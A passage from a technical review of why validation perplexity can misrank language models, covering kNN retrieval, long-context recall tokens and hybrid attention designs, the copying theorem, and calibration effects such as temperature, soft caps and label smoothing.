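Retrieval lowered validation perplexity for both models, but repetition was the only quality score that improved for both, and it improved slightly. GPT-2's small gain in MAUVE became a small loss under another sampling method. The generated text's higher perplexity under GPT-3 is weak evidence of worse writing, because less repetitive text also tends to have higher perplexity.

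Three English teachers and editors then each compared the same 45 pairs of GPT-2 continuations, one generated with retrieval and one without. They preferred the one without retrieval 51 percent of the time and the one with it 49 percent. All three agreed on only 17 pairs, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A sample this small can rule out only a large difference. Allowing for some correlation between judgments of the same pair, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true preference for the retrieval model could be anywhere from 39 to 59 percent. Reliably detecting a real 55 to 45 preference would take nearly 800 independent judgments. The texts were also poor, and in one, a person born in 1584 was still alive in 1742. Errors this serious were about as common with retrieval as without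 it.

The comparison also didn't include a larger ordinary model with a perplexity of 12.6. Three editors might not have noticed the improvement from such a model either, so the human ratings don't show that a gain from retrieval is worth less than an equal gain from size. The automatic scores, which cover far more text, and an analysis of individual tokens are stronger evidence.

### Which predictions improved

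Retrieval raised the probability of 42 percent of the human-written tokens and lowered it for the other 58 percent. For verbs, pronouns and adjectives, it helped less than 40 percent of the time. Perplexity still fell from 14.8 to 12.6, a drop of 0.16 nats per token. Since no token can lose more than 0.29 nats, the tokens that improved must have gained roughly 0.4 to 0.8 nats on average.

Changing the weight would not change the 42 percent. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) points out that, whatever the weight, a token gains probability exactly when the retrieved distribution gives it more probability than the model does. With a smaller weight, the same tokens lose probability, but each loses less.

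Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that when the model writes a long passage, the few large gains are lost among many slightly worse predictions. Sampling from the mixture is the same as drawing each token from the retrieved distribution a quarter of the time and from the model otherwise, so about 37 tokens in a 150-token continuation would come from the retrieved distribution, before any trimming of unlikely options. Many of those draws happen where the store contains little useful information. Mixing adds at most 0.29 nats to the loss at such a position, but a bad token stays in the text and affects everything after it.

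Khandelwal and colleagues inspected examples by hand and concluded that retrieval helped most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. Nishida and colleagues measured this with a larger GPT-2 and found nearly the opposite. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the retrieved probability was lower on average than the model's own. "FreeBSD", which occurred six times, had an average probability of 0.029 from retrieval and 0.320 from the model. "Song", which occurred 67,141 times, had 0.525 from retrieval and 0.421 from the model. When a token occurred fewer than ten times, it was usually missing from all 1,024 neighbours retrieved to predict it.

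These are plain averages of probabilities, which give large gains less weight than perplexity does. The gain on "Brno" outweighs about two misses like the one on "the" in a plain average, compared with 19 in perplexity. Rare tokens could therefore have a lower average probability and still contribute to the fall in perplexity.

The gain also depends on the test text. On the standard WikiText-103 test set, retrieval lowered perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74. Nishida and colleagues then built a test set with more rare phrases and less overlap with the store, where retrieval lowered perplexity only from 17.30 to 15.68. Measured in nats, this gain is about a third of the original. Anyone comparing a retrieval model with an ordinary one should therefore also report results on text that has little overlap with the store.

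### Retrieval from the model's own text

As a second cause, Wang, Song and colleagues propose that retrieval becomes less reliable as the model generates more text. The store consists of human writing, and the model's own text may not resemble any of it.

They found that the ratio of the retrieved distribution's entropy to the model's own rose as the text grew longer, and that the two distributions increasingly disagreed. Higher entropy means that the neighbours were followed by a wider range of tokens but doesn't prove that those tokens were wrong, so this evidence is indirect. They also suggest, but did not test, that retrieval may stop a model from recovering after a mistake, because a strange sentence can bring up neighbours with strange continuations.

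Translation may avoid much of this problem. Zhong and colleagues report that TRIME translated German into English significantly better than an earlier system that added kNN retrieval to a translation model. A translation is short and has to follow its source sentence, so it has less room to drift. For the same reason, Wang, Song and colleagues accept the earlier gains in translation but argue that those gains are weak evidence of how retrieval affects long, open-ended writing.

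### Knowledge and reasoning tasks

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested retrieval on three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used two stores, one holding 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other holding 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. They chose the settings that gave the lowest perplexity and used those settings for every task.

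The general store lowered Llama 2's perplexity per word on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 9.74, and the other two models improved by about 4 percent. But on 11 tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, 27 of the 33 scores fell, five rose and one stayed the same. Most changes were small, with an average drop of 0.6 points. The textbook store lowered Llama 2's perplexity on textbooks from 7.90 to 7.23, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.8 to 13.5.

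Geng and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps with simpler tasks that depend on matching patterns, such as judging whether a review is positive. Their evidence is weak. With the general store, the two Llama models improved on 11 of 18 scores on such tasks, and the average change was only 0.2 points.

Some errors came from retrieving contexts that looked similar but meant something different. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, one model correctly answered Tesco without retrieval but answered Asda with it, because the datastore contained a passage in which "Asda" followed "Supermarket giant".

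Better retrieval would help only partly. Geng and colleagues built stores that included the test questions and their answers, and made sure the correct answer was always among the neighbours.

| Test | Perplexity of the answer, without → with retrieval | Score, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.8 → 9.4 | 55.8 → 95.6 |
| Natural Questions | 112.6 → 8.9 | 23.6 → 46.4 |
| HotpotQA | 158.3 → 8.2 | 25.1 → 49.9 |

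A perplexity of 9 means that the correct tokens had an average probability of about 0.11. That is much higher than 0.01, but another token can still be more probable and be chosen instead. OpenBookQA is multiple choice, so the correct answer only has to score higher than a few alternatives, which may be why its score rose so much more.

Measuring the loss on correct task answers would have given an earlier warning. When Geng and colleagues tuned the retrieval weight on the correct answers to OpenBookQA and HotpotQA questions, using the ordinary store, the best weight was close to zero, even though retrieval had lowered the loss on Wikipedia text.

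### Choosing when to retrieve

Since retrieval worsens predictions for most tokens, an obvious remedy is to use it only where it is likely to help. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023), mixing in retrieval lowered the base model's perplexity from 21.75 to 19.17. An oracle that picked the better weight for each token after seeing the answer reached 14.23. No real system can match that, because choosing this way leaks the answer, as the faulty gate in Parameter Golf did.

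The gains are much smaller when the weight is set without knowing the correct next token. In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to set the weight for each token based on the model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the memory. The memory was a network trained to imitate retrieval. A fixed weight lowered GPT-2 Large's perplexity from 10.45 to 9.58, and the adjustable weight lowered it to 9.61. Adding a second memory brought it to 9.37.

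Replacing the store with a network that imitates it has produced better task results. In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the two on five question-answering tests. Ordinary kNN retrieval raised Mistral 7B's average from 32.1 to 32.6, and the network raised it to 36.1. However, they tuned the mixing weight for each task when using the network but fixed it at 0.1 for kNN, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

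The improvement probably occurs because the imitation gives every token some probability, so it can avoid many of the small losses. In examples from *Memory Decoder* (2025), kNN retrieval lowered the probability of ordinary words such as "on". A learned memory kept those probabilities closer to the base model's and raised the probability of one rare fact from 1.6 to 68.9 percent.

In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained such memories on 300 billion tokens and mixed them in using the same formula. Pairing each of three models with a memory of its own size raised 47 of 51 task scores. The memory doubles the number of parameters, so a fairer comparison is with a larger model. A 1.4-billion-parameter model with an equally large memory averaged 34.4, compared with 33.9 for an ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model.

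They also replaced the memory with an ordinary language model of the same size, trained on the same specialist text with the same compute. On a biology test, a small Qwen3 model scored 5.4 alone, 13.0 mixed with the ordinary model and 23.2 mixed with the memory. Mixing distributions can therefore improve task performance, but the gain depends heavily on how the second distribution is trained. These studies measured answers to benchmark questions, so they don't show whether learned memories also improve long pieces of writing.

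The best weight for answering questions can also be far from the best weight for perplexity. Lu and colleagues added a separate store of questions and answers to their model. When their weighting network controlled the store's influence, three question-answering scores rose by only 0.8 to 1.2 points. The network had learned to set weights while the store was empty or nearly so, and it gave the store little influence. When they instead used a separate test to accept or reject each stored answer, and gave accepted answers a weight of 0.8, the scores rose by 7.9 to 8.9 points. At any weight above 0.5, the stored token always has the highest probability, so a program that always picks the most likely token will copy the answer. But at 0.8, a wrong answer can add 1.6 nats of loss per token, more than five times the maximum at 0.25, the weight that suited WikiText-103.

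## How the average hides failures of recall over long texts

The kNN-LM lowered its perplexity through large gains on a minority of tokens. A new architecture can also do the reverse, getting much worse on a small group of tokens while tiny gains on all the others keep its perplexity the same. These losses are especially easy to miss on tokens that depend on something far back in the text, like a surname that appeared once twenty pages earlier, because such tokens are rare.

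### An example with one recall token in a hundred

Suppose that a model can predict 1 percent of the tokens in a validation text well only by looking up an earlier passage, while the others depend mostly on the words just before them. If $f$ is the share of recall tokens, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-f)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}+f\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recall}}$$

Two invented models show how little the second term matters when $f$ is 0.01:

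| | Loss on other tokens | Probability of the correct recall token | Loss on recall tokens | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.40 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.377 | 10.77 |
| Model B | 2.35 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.373 | 10.72 |

Model B can recall hardly anything from earlier in the text, yet it has the lower perplexity because it gives the correct token only about 5 percent more probability everywhere that recall isn't needed.

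The share of tokens that depend on distant text varies with how that dependence is defined. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) doubled the context of three long-context models, from starting lengths of 2,000 tokens or more. In almost all settings, more than 40 percent of tokens became easier to predict, and fewer became harder. Distant text therefore helps with many tokens, but for most of them the help is probably slight and comes from knowing the topic or style. A model could make all of these small gains and still be unable to retrieve a name from much earlier in the text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* warns that low perplexity on a very long input may reflect only how well a model handles local information.

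### LongPPL: perplexity on the tokens that need distant text

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) begins with LongEval, a test in which a model has to find a value in one of many labelled lines. Most of a correct answer is a set phrase that repeats the question, and only the value requires a lookup. Perplexity on the value tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the set phrase was almost unrelated to it.

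Ordinary documents don't come with their lookup tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues used a strong model to find them. The evaluator model scores each token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only the last $K$ tokens of it:

$$\mathrm{gain}(x_i)=\log p(x_i\mid \text{long context})-\log p(x_i\mid \text{short context})$$

In the main experiments, $K$ was 4,096. A token counts as a key token if it meets two criteria. Its gain must exceed 2, which means the long context makes it at least 7.4 times as probable. Its log probability with the long context must also exceed −2, a probability of about 0.14, which removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the extra text. On LongEval, the gain alone separated value tokens from the rest with 85.6 percent accuracy, and the two criteria together reached 98.2 percent. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens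 only.

Fang and colleagues computed both measures on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, then compared them with scores on three benchmarks. LongBench consists mainly of realistic tasks, such as summarising and answering questions about several documents. LongEval and RULER use artificial tasks, such as finding a planted fact. A good measure would have a correlation near −1 with benchmark scores, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

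| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity with extra weight on high-gain tokens | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

The middle row shows the result of keeping every token and multiplying the weight of the high-gain ones by up to five. The weak result suggests that ordinary tokens still dominate the average unless the evaluator removes them.

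Ordinary perplexity may look worse here than it is. LongPPL includes a rule for matching tokens between models with different tokenisers, which suggests that the tested models did not all share one. If so, their raw perplexities per token were not comparable. A training experiment separately supports the importance of key tokens. When Fang and colleagues weighted high-gain tokens more heavily while fine-tuning Llama 2 on long books, its LongEval accuracy after 100 steps was 46 percent, against 24 percent with the ordinary loss. When they trained on scientific papers instead, the two losses gave equal accuracy after 100 steps.

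LongPPL has no advantage where the text is short. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested it on written-out reasoning with Gemma 3 4B. LongPPL's rank correlation was 0.60 or 0.62, depending on the settings, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning fitted within the short context, so there was no distant text to correct for.

### The copying theorem

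Veličković and colleagues proved that averaging can hide an error even when a model fails at the whole task. In their task, the model has to copy a string of bits, so if it reads 01010 and a stop symbol, it has to write 01010.

The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the usual kind for generating text, whose position encodings meet a condition called compactness, as most common ones do. The model always outputs its most probable bit, and its log probabilities never fall below some fixed floor. The main assumption is that the model can correctly copy every prefix of some infinite string, always giving the correct bit a probability above one half by at least a fixed margin. Under these conditions, for every sufficiently long prefix there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly, and the perplexities of the two strings can be arbitrarily close.

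The proof uses a continuity result by Pasten and colleagues from 2025. If two long inputs end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, the model's output distributions for them are nearly the same. Flipping one bit in a 10,000-bit string that the model copies correctly changes only a tiny fraction of the input, so the model's probabilities barely change. At every step the most probable bit is still the one from the original string, so the model outputs the original and gets the flipped bit wrong.

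The error adds one large term to a sum of $N$ terms, and the average divides it by $N$. Suppose a model gives each correct bit a probability of 0.99, and $N$ is 1,000. The perplexity of the original string is 1.010. On the altered string, the model gives the flipped bit a probability of about 0.01, which adds 4.6 nats to the total and raises the perplexity to 1.015. The floor on log probabilities limits the size of any single error, so the average always dilutes it. For the same reason, the altered string gives almost no training signal for correcting the mistake.

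Veličković and colleagues compute the score while feeding the model its own output, whereas an ordinary evaluation feeds it the correct bits. Their argument should still hold in an ordinary evaluation, because the last symbol then differs at only one further step, which adds at most one more large term to the sum divided by $N$. They also consider random sampling, where the model will probably produce the original string only if its uncertainty about each bit and the shift caused by the flip are both small compared with $1/N$.

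The researchers tested the prediction on a small Transformer trained only to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, Google's general-purpose model, which they prompted to copy. They used one string of all zeros and another that differed only in ending with a 1. As the strings grew longer, the models' output distributions for the two became more alike, the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed, and the perplexities moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisy because it sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too soon. The failures may also not be purely failures of recall, since a model has to count the zeros to put the 1 in the right place, and Transformers count badly.

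The theorem establishes little about ordinary text. It shows that a bad string exists, but gives no estimate of how often people write anything like it or how long it has to be for a particular model. Sentences usually differ in many words, and a natural document seldom contains one decisive symbol in a uniform background, though a long table of account numbers might come close. The theorem also doesn't compare architectures, so it gives no reason to expect the model with lower perplexity to copy worse. The paper's other argument, about accuracy and confidence, does not depend on length.

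### Models with a fixed-size memory

Attention in an ordinary Transformer, or full attention, stores two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value. To predict the next token, the network computes a query, compares it with all the keys, and reads out mostly the values whose keys match. Nothing earlier is lost, but the memory grows with the text. Linear attention instead adds every key and value into one matrix of fixed size:

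$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_t^{\top}q_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the key, value and query for token $t$, and $o_t$ is the layer's output. Stored items interfere with one another unless their keys are very different. Newer versions either let old contents fade or overwrite what was stored under a similar key. State-space models such as Mamba also have a fixed-size memory.

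A fixed-size memory limits how much text a model can copy. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model's memory has $|S|$ possible states, the model fails to copy a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$ with probability greater than $1-|S|/D^L$. There are $D^L$ possible strings, and a model cannot reproduce two different strings from the same state. This limit is high in practice, since 1,000 numbers of 32 bits could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But a model with enough memory to hold the text still has to learn to use that memory. In the paper's experiments, Transformers learned to copy strings of 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model needed.

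A test of trained models clearly shows that perplexity can rank models wrongly for a particular use. Researchers put a phone book in the prompt and asked for one person's number. Pythia Transformers were much better at finding the number than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models have lower perplexity on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

A few months earlier, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, had traced a difference in perplexity to particular tokens. They called a token a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text but at most 1,250 times in training. After "Tim Rice", for instance, the second "Rice" is a recall token, because the model is unlikely to have memorised the pair. Such tokens made up 6.4 percent of the Pile. Their models with about 360 million parameters had these perplexities:

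| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

Hyena and RWKV are two designs without full attention. RWKV's overall perplexity is only 4 percent higher than the Transformer's, but its weakness is concentrated in recall tokens. It predicts 94 percent of the text better than the Transformer does, but gives recall tokens about half as much probability. Across the designs that Arora and colleagues tested, recall tokens accounted for 82 percent of the average gap with the Transformer. A Transformer with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

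Newer designs have closed the overall gap but only part of the recall gap. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. The best linear design was Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). The table shows KDA's loss minus that of full attention for each group of tokens, using a similar definition of recall tokens. It also shows each difference multiplied by the group's share of tokens, which is the group's effect on the average.

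| Tokens | Share of text | Difference in loss | Effect on average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tokens | 98.3% | −0.02 | −0.020 |
| Recall tokens, last seen up to 511 tokens back | 1.4% | +0.07 | +0.001 |
| Recall tokens, last seen 512 or more tokens back | 0.3% | +0.33 | +0.001 |

KDA therefore has about 2 percent lower perplexity, although the published differences are rounded, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Its weakness at long distance adds only a thousandth of a nat to its average loss. But when a rare word appeared a second time, far from its first mention and after the same preceding token, the difference was 0.52 nats, so full attention gave the correct word 1.7 times as much probability as KDA did.

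KDA's weaker recall showed on tasks when the prompt supplied an exact cue. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced answers in the documents of a question-answering test so that a model could not rely on memorised facts. When asked the original question, the full-attention model gave the new answer 16.4 percent of the time and KDA gave it 14.4 percent of the time. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the full-attention model gave it 73.8 percent of the time and KDA 60.3 percent.

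DeltaNet, another linear design, predicted 56 percent of the tokens in a second copy of a 2,048-token passage, compared with 95.4 percent for full attention. On a 4,096-token passage, it did no better than if it had not seen the first copy. After fine-tuning on copying, the same network reached 99.8 percent at that length, so lack of storage had not caused the failure. Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that ordinary training does too little to teach linear models recall, because recall helps predict so few tokens.

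For the last fifth of training, they then repeated some sentences in the training text and gave extra weight to tokens that benefited from distant context. Averaged over four linear designs, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 points, while average perplexity on two standard tests got worse by 2.0. A team using perplexity to choose between training methods would have rejected the one that improved recall.

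### Hybrids and MiniMax's return to full attention

Many developers now combine a few full-attention layers with layers that need less compute. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, list Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use linear attention this way. Gemma 4 instead uses sliding-window attention, in which a layer reads only a limited number of recent tokens. In linear hybrids, the full-attention layers appear to look up the information, while the linear layers help determine what to look for (*Who Asks, Who Answers*, 2026).

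The proportion of full-attention layers affects recall much more than most other scores. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Going from one full-attention layer per 24 linear layers to one per three changed the average score on six short language tasks by less than 1 percent, but nearly doubled recall on RULER. Most designs then matched an ordinary Transformer. The researchers warn that developers often choose the proportion by minimising the loss, which mainly reflects short-range prediction. All their models had a context of 4,096 tokens, so the best proportion for much longer texts may differ.

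MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found a similar problem at a larger scale. Its model MiniMax-Text-01 combined linear and full attention, but its later M2, with 230 billion parameters, used full attention throughout. Haohai Sun, the head of pre-training, explained the change in a post titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, including MMLU and LongBench, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. The team built substitute measures for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether those measures would still predict real performance in a bigger model. Sun also cited two practical reasons, which were that linear attention had less mature software and was more sensitive to low numerical precision.

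MiniMax also tried converting M2 to a sliding-window hybrid by further training. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the scores before any fine-tuning on answers:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
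| MTOB, translation into English from reference material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

These are task scores, so they don't show what the validation loss would have been. They do show that a fault can be undetectable at 32,000 tokens and large at 128,000. Sun's explanation is that the attention patterns responsible for retrieval form early in training, and later training can hardly move them to the layers that still have full attention. If so, the result is stronger evidence against converting a finished model into a hybrid than against hybrids in general.

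Other teams have had better results. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes sliding-window hybrids that matched or beat full attention once each layer could learn to give little or no attention to any token. Sun had said that MiniMax's problem was unrelated to this mechanism. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter linear hybrid with a closely matched Transformer and reports that the hybrid improved on the Transformer by 14.1 percent on RULER at 64,000 tokens. The hybrid also reached the same MMLU score with 49 percent fewer training tokens. Its average loss was lower too, so in this case the model with lower perplexity also had better recall. MiniMax has since moved to a hybrid with sparse attention, which reads only selected tokens, in M3.

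### What a breakdown by token type can find

The check that takes the least computation is to take the losses the evaluator already has and average them separately for different kinds of token. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, recommend reporting the loss on all tokens, the loss on content words and similar tokens that don't complete a repeated phrase, and the loss on tokens that complete a repeated run of five. They compared a Transformer, a purely recurrent model without attention, and a hybrid, each with a billion parameters. Late in training, the recurrent model had about the same overall loss as the Transformer, but its loss was lower on the content words and 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on the repeated runs. The hybrid did as well as the Transformer on the repeated runs and had the lowest loss of the three on the content words.

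The same breakdown would probably have exposed Mamba's weakness before anyone tested it on a phone book, because a name followed by its number is the kind of repeated pair that the breakdown isolates. Finding KDA's weakness also requires sorting recall tokens by their distance from the previous occurrence, since most were last seen nearby. *Just read twice* (2024) did this by looking separately at pairs whose two occurrences lay at least 1,024 tokens apart. For MiniMax's sliding-window hybrid, the texts would have had to be much longer than 32,000 tokens, with the first mention out of reach of the windows. A validation set cut into blocks of 8,192 tokens contains no such cases.

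A breakdown by repeated phrases would be much less likely to reveal the fault in MiniMax's earlier hybrid. When an answer depends on combining two facts from different places, the token that states the answer may not complete a phrase that appeared earlier. LongPPL could include some of these tokens, because it selects tokens that an evaluator model predicts better with distant text, but only where the evaluator can do the reasoning itself.

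A model can also predict most of an answer's tokens correctly and still get the answer wrong. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested KDA on retrieving numbers and codes hidden in long texts. When given the correct earlier tokens of the answer at each step, as in a perplexity test, it predicted 91.9 percent of the tokens correctly. When it had to write the whole answer itself, it succeeded 45.9 percent of the time, on a slightly wider set of tasks. A single wrong token makes a code wrong, so at 92 percent per token, a ten-token answer would be fully correct only about 43 percent of the time if the errors were independent.

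## Confidence, calibration and sharpened distributions

Perplexity can rank two models wrongly even on a single prediction, without averaging over a long text. It depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a model that picks the right answer more often can still have higher perplexity if it is too confident in its wrong answers.

### Accuracy and confidence in one number

Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions. It is right a share $a$ of the time, and it always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$. The correct answer therefore has probability $c$ when the model is right and $1-c$ when it is wrong, so the average loss is

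$$\mathcal{L}(a,c)=-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Two invented models show the problem:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Loss with confidence set to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.611 |
| Model B | 75% | 0.90 | 0.655 | 0.562 |

Model A has the lower loss although B is right more often. The loss on each mistake is 2.30 nats for B and only 0.92 for A.

At a given accuracy, the loss is lowest when the model is calibrated ($c=a$). The loss then depends only on accuracy, and B's becomes lower than A's. The difference between the two loss columns is the calibration error, which is 0.022 nats for A and 0.092 nats for B.

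The usual way to remove calibration error is to fit a temperature. An evaluator divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$ before the softmax, and chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on separate held-out text. A temperature of 2 lowers B's confidence from 0.90 to 0.75, and a temperature of 0.48 raises A's from 0.60 to 0.70. Accuracy stays the same because the temperature doesn't change which answer is most probable.

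A real model's confidence varies between predictions, so one temperature may not be enough to calibrate it. Suppose that model C is also right 75 percent of the time. Its confidence is 0.9 on half of the questions, where it is right 60 percent of the time, and 0.6 on the other half, where it is right 90 percent of the time. Its probabilities should therefore be flatter on the first half and sharper on the second. The best single temperature, about 3.1, lowers C's loss from 0.768 to 0.663, which is still worse than the calibrated loss of 0.611 for model A, a less accurate model. Using a separate temperature for each half would lower C's loss to 0.499.

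### How well calibrated base models are

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much recalibration could improve 45 base models (models before any post-training) with 7 million to 72 billion parameters. They fitted several corrections that used only the model's output probabilities, then scored them on other texts from an August 2026 web crawl. Even the best correction lowered a model's loss by less than 0.34 percent.

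Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. It was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for the two model families for which it was computed.

Calibration should therefore seldom change the ranking of base models on ordinary web text unless they are nearly tied. For example, two sets of 1.28-billion-parameter models, trained on different corpora, differed in loss by about 1 percent. Recalibration lowered the loss of one set by 0.16 percent and the other by 0.04 percent.

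The drop in loss from recalibrating a model is only a lower bound on its calibration error, because a better correction might lower the loss further. Fitting a single temperature to the 70-million-parameter Pythia model made its loss very slightly worse, which could be mistaken for a sign of perfect calibration. But a correction with a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary lowered the same model's loss by 0.0036 bits per byte.

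Good calibration also doesn't make a model useful. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it ignores the context and always outputs each token's overall frequency.

### Iso-perplexity curves

Veličković and colleagues used the two-way classifier to work out how much accuracy a model needs to justify higher confidence. If the old model's loss is $\mathcal{L}$ and the new model's confidence is $c'$, the two have equal perplexity when the new model's accuracy is

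$$a'=\frac{\mathcal{L}+\ln(1-c')}{\ln(1-c')-\ln c'}$$

Plotting $a'$ against the change in confidence gives an iso-perplexity curve. A new model below the curve has higher perplexity than the old one, even if it is more accurate. The table applies the formula to three old models, each with a confidence of 0.6.

| New confidence | Accuracy needed if the old model had 50% | If it had 70% | If it had 90% |
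|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 57.9% | 67.5% | 77.0% |
| 0.80 | 64.6% | 70.5% | 76.3% |
| 0.90 | 72.3% | 76.0% | 79.7% |
| 0.99 | 84.7% | 86.5% | 88.2% |

Model B falls just short of the 76.0 percent it would need to tie with A. The last column shows the opposite error, where a large drop in accuracy leaves perplexity unchanged. A model that is right 76.3 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.8 ties with one that is right 90 percent of the time at 0.6. The tie is less strange if a program samples answers from the models, because the second model, which is underconfident, would then be right only 58 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the first.

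To see how often such errors happen in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer on parity, the task of telling whether a bit string has an odd or even number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 bits. The researchers saved the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps and tested each saved version on new strings.

On strings of familiar lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so perplexity was a good guide to accuracy. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so versions with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate version on long strings had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident. Fitting a temperature on short strings would probably not have prevented this, because confidence and accuracy rose together on short strings.

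All the versions came from one training run on a task where Transformers generalize poorly to longer inputs. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking can reverse on unfamiliar data, but not how often it reverses when the models have different architectures.

### Output caps and label smoothing

Some design choices change how peaked a model's probabilities are. Google's Gemma 2 limits each raw output score $s$ with a soft cap, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives as

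$$s'=30\tanh(s/30)$$

Scores of 15 and 10 become 13.9 and 9.6. If those were the only two options, the probability of the first would fall from 0.993 to 0.985. Larger scores shrink more, and no score can exceed 30.

Designers use caps because output scores can grow out of control during training. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares the cap with two other common remedies, weight decay and z-loss, which add a penalty to the training loss. Of the three, only the cap changes the model itself, so it affects every perplexity measured afterwards.

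The formula doesn't show whether a model trained with a cap will be less confident, because the network can learn larger raw scores to compensate. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) even describes capping as a way to steer models towards overconfidence. Measuring the effect on perplexity requires training the same network with and without the cap.

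The effect of label smoothing is easier to predict. Ordinary training aims to give the token that occurs a probability of 1. Label smoothing moves a small share $\epsilon$ of that target to the whole vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so the network learns to approximate

$$\tilde P(x)=(1-\epsilon)P(x)+\frac{\epsilon}{V}$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, a network that fits this target perfectly gives each likely token about nine tenths of its true probability. This increases the loss by up to 0.105 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to at most 11.1. The ranking of the tokens by probability stays the same.

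Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models to follow instructions, then tested them on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Smoothing reduced the models' calibration error while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. It helped the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models less than the 8-billion-parameter one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how confident a small network with a large vocabulary can become. They did not compare perplexities, but judging by the arithmetic above, smoothing could raise perplexity by several percent without making the answers noticeably worse.

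### Sharpening during generation

People who use a language model rarely sample from the exact distribution that perplexity scores. A temperature below 1 sharpens it:

$$q_T(x)\propto q(x)^{1/T}$$

Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes unlikely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. It produced better text than beam search, an older method that looks for the most probable text overall.

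Like sparsemax, nucleus sampling gives some tokens zero probability, so its perplexity on almost any long human text is infinite, even though it improves the model's writing.

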